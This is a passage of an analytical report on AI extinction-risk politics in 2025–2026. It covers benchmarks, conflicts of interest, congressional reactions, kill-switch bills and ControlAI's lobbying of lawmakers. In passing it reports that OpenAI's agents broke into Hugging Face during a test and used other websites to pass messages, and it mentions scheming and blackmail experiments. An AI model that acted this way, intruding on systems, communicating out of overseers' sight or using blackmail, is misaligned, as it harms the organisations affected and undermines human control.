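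Scores on the Remote Labor Index look almost flat by comparison. The index uses finished projects from freelancers, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans, which typically took them more than ten hours. An AI agent succeeds only if human judges think a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. A model that does most of a project well but delivers a corrupted video file gets no credit for it.

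Scoring a whole project can hide progress on its parts. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of projects (0.8^20), while one that is right 95% of the time will finish about 36%. A test of single steps would show a modest improvement, but the index would show a jump from about 1% to 36%. The low scores of early 2026 were therefore good evidence of what agents could do then, but weak evidence that freelancers had years to prepare. Developers have since released much stronger models.

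A legislator worried about jobs should probably give most weight to the Remote Labor Index, although it leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. None of the three measures estimates the chance of extinction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need skills such as kitchen design, and people could keep control of a system that scored highly on all three.

### His ties to companies

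Hendrycks has advised companies whose products he tests and whose work his bills would regulate. He became safety adviser to Musk's xAI in 2023 and told TIME that he held no equity and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. When he became an adviser to Scale AI in 2024, he said he would earn $12 a year, again without equity (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*).

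The most serious complaint concerned Gray Swan, an AI security company Hendrycks co-founded. It launched publicly in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, and Gorrell argued in an article that developers might buy its testing tools to comply with the bill. Hendrycks answered that the bill required audits of whether companies had done what they said, which Gray Swan did not intend to offer. His answer didn't fully address the objection, because a company could use Gray Swan's tools to prepare for someone else's audit.

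On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay as an unpaid adviser, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". Astral Codex Ten valued the stake at about $20 million. If that is roughly right, it's hard to believe he supported the bill for money. The original arrangement was still a mistake, since it let opponents discuss his finances in the weeks before the vote.

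Giving up equity doesn't remove every conflict, because an adviser may still want to keep his access to a company. In July 2025 critics attacked xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without publishing safety tests. Hendrycks said the company had done some tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Fortune (2025), but outsiders couldn't check the results. He may have done more good by staying at xAI than by leaving, but the public can't know. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company, has since become president of Hendrycks's centre. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports Kim's claim that xAI dismissed him shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders.

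Scale AI's financial interest in the benchmarks is harder to assess. The company sells data that developers use to improve their models, so it can profit from tests that expose weaknesses and from tests that show rapid progress. The best protection against bias is for other people to repeat the tests, which is easier for an exam with fixed answers than for an index that depends on human judges.

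## Warnings to Congress in late 2026 and what followed

California's legislators passed SB 53 about a year after the veto of SB 1047. In September 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress responded within days to a warning about extinction risk from AI, but none of their proposals had become law by early December.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed on the 21st that its own models were responsible, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Over the following weeks several other members sent OpenAI questions about the incident.

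### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after four months and quitting the AI industry. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that Coxon also gave up his equity in Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

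Two researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years. Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

Coxon's sentence is mainly a claim about what developers believe. Hubinger and Marks could confirm their own beliefs but not those of thousands of colleagues. The three also meant different things. Coxon's date was about four years away and Hubinger's was ten, and only Hubinger's statement gave a probability. Coxon's decision to give up his shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

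Members of Congress began to respond almost at once. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes several proposals on 9 September. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and aircraft, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for urgent talks with China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said "this is scary stuff" on a television talk show.

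Most of the lawmakers who called for action were Democrats. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that the reaction was still broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that it included lawmakers who rarely engage with the subject. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Hindustan Times that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. He may be right about most members of Congress, since Bengio and Russell testified to only one Senate subcommittee in 2023.

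On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for government regulation and for slower development of the most advanced systems, so that researchers could understand the dangers better. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate with each other and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, which asked only for the tools needed to slow development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours they agreed with him.

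### The closed briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, invited senators of both parties to an hour-long private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed three speakers, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Cotra is an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so she could tell senators what AI agents had already done as well as what they might do.

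The programme included nobody from the leading AI companies. It also had no one like LeCun or Narayanan to argue that the danger is small or distant, so senators who relied on the briefing alone would not have learned how much experts disagree.

The meeting was closed, so most of what is public comes from Hinton's remarks to reporters. Asked how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit also quoted him as calling the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and saying that AI was now designing better AI. He called this recursive self-improvement, a loose use of the term because people still directed the research at the leading companies.

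NDTV Profit does not report how many members came or which parties they belonged to. According to an automatic summary above an article by Fourlis (2026), *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, in the Greek edition of HuffPost, Hinton proposed a law requiring shutdown mechanisms, and Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, objected that it might harm innovation. HuffPost warns that such summaries can contain errors, and this one doesn't specify whether Paul objected at the briefing. There is no good public evidence that the briefing changed any senator's mind.

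Hinton gave Congress a year to act, but he did not mean that disaster would follow as soon as the year ended. He said that many researchers now expect superintelligence in only a few years, while people once expected it in 30 or 50. He didn't explain how he got from a few years to one. But laws take time to come into force. New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it, so even a federal law passed within Hinton's deadline might not be in force when the year ends.

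### The people who argued against haste

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he wanted members to meet the heads of AI companies instead. The House had four working days left before the election campaign, and Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres.

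President Trump went further. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and after Amodei's essay he dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. At the United Nations on 22 September he promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He also said American documents would replace "artificial" with "super". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a technical meaning. Trump had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, however, so he did not oppose every safeguard.

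Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the warnings as little more than fear of data centres and of change, put into well-written tweets. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that he thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. He was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's researchers, because the Pentagon had declared the company a threat to its supply chain and Anthropic was suing over the declaration.

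Some Democrats also had doubts. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" of Coxon, and added that anyone who had brought them such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". One remark can't show how common this reaction is, but it does show that warning about extinction can make campaigners less credible to politicians. Campaigners may not notice this, because few politicians would say it to a visiting researcher's face.

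Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, said in September that lawmakers needed to "act urgently". *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that one of his staff had built an AI program, which produced a memo that month recommending hearings "rather than a bill". The memo also suggested that he avoid echoing Coxon because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. His office says he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the memo is poor evidence of what he thought.

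On 29 September Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

### The proposals and their status in December

Members had several proposals to choose from, and most of the sponsors had started work before Coxon resigned.

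| Proposal | When it became public | Main idea | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | 23 July | The government could order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan) | Grew out of a draft published in June | Federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with limits on new state rules | Trahan had outlined a revision but not published the text |
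| Catastrophic-risk bill (Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune) | Thune confirmed in late July that he was working on it | Developers would test models with government experts | Not law; the sponsors had published no text by mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Greg Casar) | 23 September | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Not law, with little prospect in a Republican Congress |
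| House or joint select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego proposed one in the week of 8 September | A single panel to study AI | No announcement; House Democrats can create one in January |

The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that companies would do just enough to meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety. That is possible, but he assumes they would otherwise do more than the standard requires, and OpenAI did not contain its agents in July despite having strong reasons to.

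More seriously, the bill might not apply to the incident its sponsors cited. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Sanders and Casar's bill is much more ambitious. It would create a cabinet department for AI and pause advanced development until the department had written safety rules. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke it. A few employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,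 2026).

The ban's scope depends on a definition that its sponsors have worded in two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AGI as well as superintelligence, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some existing models. The wording quoted in Common Dreams is narrower because it requires AI to exceed people across most domains. A legislator who wanted to ban only superintelligence could support the second version and oppose the first.

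Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Lieu wanted a vote on his bill before that date. In November, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking leadership post, so he will have more say over what the House does next year. There is no sign that they chose him because of AI.

The House can create a select committee without the president's signature. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that the House will settle its committees in the rules it adopts when the new Congress meets. Lieu had privately proposed an AI committee to the Democratic leaders, but some members feared that it would take over work from existing committees. On 3 December, Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a new task force, on corruption rather than AI, in his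 *SPEAKER-DESIGNATE JEFFRIES STATEMENT ANNOUNCING HOUSE DEMOCRATIC TASK FORCE ON CORRUPTION* (2026).

### Data centres in the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. AI had some part in the campaign, mostly because many voters did not want data centres near their homes. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote, fewer than named any other issue (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

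The two results are compatible if the pollsters asked different questions. Someone can count data centres among several major factors and still choose the cost of living when asked to name only one. Buchanan also found that respondents thought Democrats should crack down on several industries, including AI companies, health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can therefore expect support for regulating AI, but few will lose their seats over the issue.

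The side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, so the total exaggerates how widespread the opposition was. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that AI executives' public warnings about jobs and other risks had added to people's anxieties. Fear of extinction may have been one of those anxieties, but none of these polls or ballot measures isolates it.

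Industry money did not decide the election either. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, had announced about $100 million in funding and supported candidates in both parties. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that such groups struggled to turn spending into victories.

After the election Jeffries talked mostly about other subjects. *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems* (Figueroa and Miranda) lists priorities including health costs, immigration and the war in Iran, but not AI. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members plan for 2027, and its latest entries concern Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia chips that reached China and the government's use of surveillance technology. The alarm may have faded,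 but this is weak evidence, because the House was away for six weeks of the autumn and new majorities usually start with what they campaigned on.

### What the dates can separate

Coxon cannot have caused the Kill Switch Act, because Lieu and Moran introduced it almost seven weeks before he resigned. They cited the break-in, which probably explains why they acted that week but is less likely to explain what they wrote. Two days is very little time to draft a bill, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that several AI safety groups were already backing it on the day it appeared. If the sponsors had designed the bill around the break-in, they would probably also have made sure it covered incidents during testing. The simplest explanation is that they had most of a draft ready and the incident gave them an opportunity to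 introduce it, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

The Senate's catastrophic-risk bill also predates Coxon's post. Thune, the Republican majority leader, told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates Sanders's bill to 3 September, but this is probably a mistake for the 23rd, because Solender quoted Sanders on the 11th as saying that he would introduce it "soon". Coxon may have hurried Sanders but did not convert him, since Sanders had discussed AI with Hinton in public the year before and his office justified the bill mainly by the recent incidents.

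The case that Coxon prompted the wave of public statements is much stronger. OpenAI's disclosure had been public for seven weeks without prompting similar statements, and the wave began within about a day of his post. It is hard to believe that dozens of members would have spoken up that week if he had resigned quietly.

But employees had also warned of catastrophe in earlier years, before any AI agents had broken into another company, and Congress reacted less. The incident and the resignation probably reinforced each other. The incident made it easier to imagine AI out of control, and the resignation gave politicians a person and a quotation to respond to. If each would have achieved little alone, there is no good way to say what share of the reaction was due to Coxon. The letters that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI on 9 September fit this explanation. The senators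 wrote the day after Coxon's post, but they asked about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

In the same few days, six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more websites to pass messages, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Members were also eight weeks from an election. They had seen polls and local protests well before September, though the November vote can't have caused what they said in September.

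Of the causes, company lobbying is the hardest to place in time, because most of it happens in private. OpenAI called for national rules one day after Coxon's post, but its policy chief said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) identified OpenAI as the strongest supporter of the Senate talks. Yet Altman told a conference on 15 September that companies could pace the technology safely without regulation. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer federal rules, since they may replace differing state laws. We therefore can't infer from its support how far it was responding to the danger.

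The accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and its outside audits are a milder form of the scrutiny he had proposed. The essay may have prompted the accord, but the timing also fits other explanations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was eager to counter bad publicity about AI before the election, and a voluntary agreement gives companies and the president something to cite when legislators ask for a binding one.

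### How far the warnings got

Of the five steps of influence, the September warnings clearly achieved exposure, and dozens of members took a public position. Belief is harder to establish, because a politician can call for action in response to a frightening news story without thinking that AI might kill everyone. The anonymous committee member thought Coxon was wrong but still supported a formal act, the creation of a select committee, because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI.

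Most of the formal acts resulted more from the break-in or earlier work than from Coxon's warning. His warning seems to have helped the proposal for a select committee most, but Democratic leaders had not announced one by early December. The accord was also a formal act, but the president who signed it had just called the danger a hoax.

No federal law followed. California enacted rules for independent auditors of AI products that month, but its legislators had voted on them before Coxon resigned, because their regular session ends by the end of August in election years.

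The new Congress will be more willing to regulate, but Democrats cannot do it alone if Trump refuses to sign. Two weeks after the election, the Associated Press had called 257 House seats for them, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes when all 435 members vote. In the Senate, where they will hold at least 54 seats, they would need 60 votes to end debate on most bills and 67 to override a veto if all senators vote. A law within Hinton's year would therefore need either dozens of Republican votes in the House or Trump to change his mind.

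## Briefing lawmakers one by one: the ControlAI campaign

Most of the members of Congress who called for action in September 2026 were reacting to news. By then, ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had spent about two years meeting legislators in person to explain extinction risk. Its staff and supporters have published the fullest available figures on the results of these briefings, but nearly all the figures are self-reported.

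### From a cold email to a signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez (2025) describes how she got meetings with British parliamentarians. She first approached members who had shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began contacting others too, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to people who didn't answer, and tried to end each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

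Two staff members usually gave each briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Few parliamentarians had staff with time to research the subject.

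García Martínez opens by handing the parliamentarian the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and letting them read the signatories' names. She doesn't start by claiming that AI might kill everyone, because a stranger who says this has to prove it. Politicians could quote the statement without doing much, but it became a useful introduction for campaigners with a request. She then explains how developers train AI systems and describes an experiment in which models schemed. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to pass safety checks before the public uses them. She also brings press articles and cites a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

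Some parliamentarians suspect that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton, Bengio and many company employees give the same warning. That is a good reply, but her advice on the pitch doesn't mention researchers who disagree, such as LeCun. Sanders's Senate briefing also left them out.

ControlAI then asks the parliamentarian to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second praises specialised AI and adds that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The third calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

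When ControlAI showed the text to some MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were clearly wrong, as García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. But ControlAI kept the word in, so we don't know whether a milder text would have got more signatures. Tests of different messages can help answer that question, although they are done on the public, not on legislators.

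The wording also makes the statement easier to sign than it first appears. The sentence about extinction only reports what others have said, so a member can sign without thinking extinction is likely. Labour had promised binding rules in its manifesto, so a Labour MP could ask for them without opposing party policy. The statement doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI wants and which García Martínez raised more directly as members came to know the subject. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures how many parliamentarians would vote for a ban.

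### What the numbers cover

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three of those she met had signed. The most detailed later figures run to 5 May 2026 and come from a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, who describe the campaign as a five-step funnel.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cold contact | ControlAI set out to reach every parliamentarian in the UK, about 1,400 people |
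| Briefing | More than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office |
| Signature | 125 parliamentarians, of whom 93 sit at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures |
| Public statement | 20 statements about extinction risk from superintelligence |
| Parliamentary action | Two debates in the House of Lords and one proposed amendment |

This funnel resembles the five steps of influence, except that it goes from exposure to a public position without measuring belief. García Martínez treats a signature as a sign that the member understands the issue and cares about it. Some signatories probably do, but people also sign to please a constituent or a colleague.

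The post gives a conversion rate of about 48.5% among politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign. This excludes those who signed by email without a meeting, those who signed in person before the meeting started, and the many who never agreed to meet. The 125 signatories are about 9% of all British parliamentarians.

If the 160 or so meetings were all with different people and all counted towards the rate, they would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 signatories must then have been reached in other ways, such as through introductions from colleagues. We can't check this from the published figures, because one meeting can include several members and one member can have several meetings.

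The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may mean that the briefings improved, but García Martínez suggests that members found it easier to sign once they saw trusted colleagues on the list. She also mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, neither of which ControlAI caused. Parliamentarians who came through introductions may also have been more sympathetic from the start.

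ControlAI's accounts differ on when the campaign began. García Martínez writes that she and her colleagues began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and did so systematically from November. ControlAI's page about its British work also gives November, while the forum post uses December. The start date affects the claim that the campaign was unusually fast. The post's rate of about 94 signatures a year is based on 125 signatures in 16 months, but counting from September gives 20 months and 75 a year.

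García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That may be true of speeches, but the rate of new signatures appears to have slowed. The campaign gained an average of at least six or seven supporters a month until it passed 100 around December 2025, then about five a month until it reached 125 in early May. On 30 July Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125", though one might have expected a rush of new names after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The easiest people to persuade had probably signed already, and ControlAI may have been spending its time on legislation.

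### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has since taken the method abroad with very few staff. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, writes that this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. A hearing is a formal act, the fourth of the five steps, and Canada reached it quickly. But the witnesses he names include himself, a colleague, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, all of whom warn about the danger. ControlAI also had one employee in Germany. It has not published a separate figure for Germany, but the combined total for the two countries passed 100 lawmakers by March 2026.

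In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. The forum post gives separate figures of 18 members and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. Meetings with staff may matter a great deal, since staff often advise members on how to vote, but a reader could easily take the combined figure to mean over 100 members. The title of García Martínez's second article has a similar problem. Of her 140 introductory briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 were with staff alone.

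ControlAI was one of several groups that supported the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Ted Lieu's office. Lieu had signed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023, about two years before ControlAI began work in Congress, so the group can't be the reason he first took the risk seriously.

### From signatures to Parliament

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since tried to mention practical next steps earlier. ControlAI has also drafted its own measures, much as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do, so that worried members have something to propose.

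ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the group "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), Lord Fairfax asks the government to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, including extinction. He fears there might be "a window of only, say, five years" in which to do it.

In the second debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a speaker recalled Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos well before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. This is a good example of a rule that came before the technology it governs. A limit on superintelligent AI would be harder to apply than a limit of 14 days, because researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a system is superintelligent.

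With help from ControlAI, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill on 18 March. The amendment, NC12, would have let the government give a minister power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency (Sobel, 2026, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. Eleven other MPs supported the amendment, including Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent.

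NC12 has much the same gap as the American Kill Switch Act. It covers AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it might not cover a model that a company is still testing. NC12 mentions superintelligence only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report, as one example of systems that could escape human oversight and threaten national security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that this defines superintelligence, which could be a first in law, but that is a generous reading.

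The Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated it on 16 June with more than a dozen other new clauses, on subjects from food supply to the security of political parties. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that MPs rejected several of the other proposals, including a register of hostile states, which lost by 258 votes to 151. They then gave the bill its third reading, apparently without adding NC12.

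On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and restrict work that leads towards it. Offenders could face large fines or prison. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

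The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. This definition is less likely to cover an ordinary chatbot than one based on matching human performance. However, a developer might not know that a system met the definition until after building it, so the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on its restrictions on earlier work.

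Sobel's measure is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day the bill was introduced that ministers would not support a ban but were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. If they do take narrower action, the bill may have helped by making it look moderate, although the summer's hacking incidents would explain it equally well.

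### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They chose well-known and fairly successful ones that differed in method, size and subject.

| Campaign | Support gained | Time | Staff working on Parliament | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a public statement |
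| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | Supported a specific bill |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | Supported a referendum |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a group with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Signed letters to a newspaper |
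| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Unknown | Made a pledge as voters |
| Results UK (global poverty) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined cross-party groups |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a parliamentary motion |

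The post concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and that giving it more money would be among the best ways to reduce extinction risk. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they gave ControlAI a chance to comment on the draft. They disclose both facts and invite criticism.

The ranking depends heavily on which legislators are counted. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 signatories at Westminster are MPs, or roughly 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge recruited 87 in a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate as ControlAI, although the post says it was only half as fast.

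The efficiency claim is also uncertain. ControlAI gained about 31 signatories a year for each person working on Parliament. Zero Hour gained 22 if it had two such people, or 45 if it had one, though it also had volunteers. In ControlAI's favor, every other campaign started with an advantage such as famous supporters, contacts in Parliament or a public that already cared, while ControlAI had none of these and a much stranger subject.

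Some signatures also carry more political risk than others. The Big Ask's 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which the Commons hardly ever debates, so signing risked little. An MP who publicly supports a particular bill may annoy party leaders. The risk of signing ControlAI's statement probably falls somewhere in between, since the statement contains an alarming word but no detailed proposal. The first few signatories risked looking foolish, but that risk fell as more lawmakers signed.

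About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of the Big Ask campaign. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI had no comparable commitment from ministers after a similar period. Campaigns can also lose support in an election. The Conservative Environment Network's membership fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI should be better protected against such a loss because its supporters come from several parties.

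### Backbenchers and ministers

ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who can't make the government act. The supporters it names include former ministers, but British governments usually control the parliamentary timetable and enough votes to defeat an amendment. Meetings with ministers therefore matter too. According to the post, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI between October 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

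At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. The reported ratio of industry meetings to other meetings there is 8.7 to 1. That implies about 36 meetings with everyone else, but the same source also gives a figure of 28, so the exact ratio is doubtful, though the imbalance is large either way.

Ministers also meet companies to discuss investment and public contracts, and some of the executives they have met signed the extinction statement themselves. So ministers did not necessarily hear an argument against regulating superintelligence in each of the 530 meetings. But a minister who talks to companies every week will know their objections to a new rule in detail, and is much less likely to have heard the replies.

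### Paying video creators

ControlAI also tries to reach legislators through their voters, partly by paying popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel have just over 8,000 views for 2025 and 2026 combined. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has separately funded 30 video projects.

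Paid presenters can bring a message to a large audience without believing it themselves. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Trying to attract viewers can also distort the message. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. He then changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

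Viewers and subscribers can write to their representatives with ControlAI's online tools. In Britain, subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures, according to the forum post. That is at best one signature for every 1,000 emails, compared with about one for every two new people briefed. But emails cost ControlAI very little and may make members more willing to accept a meeting.

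### What nobody measured

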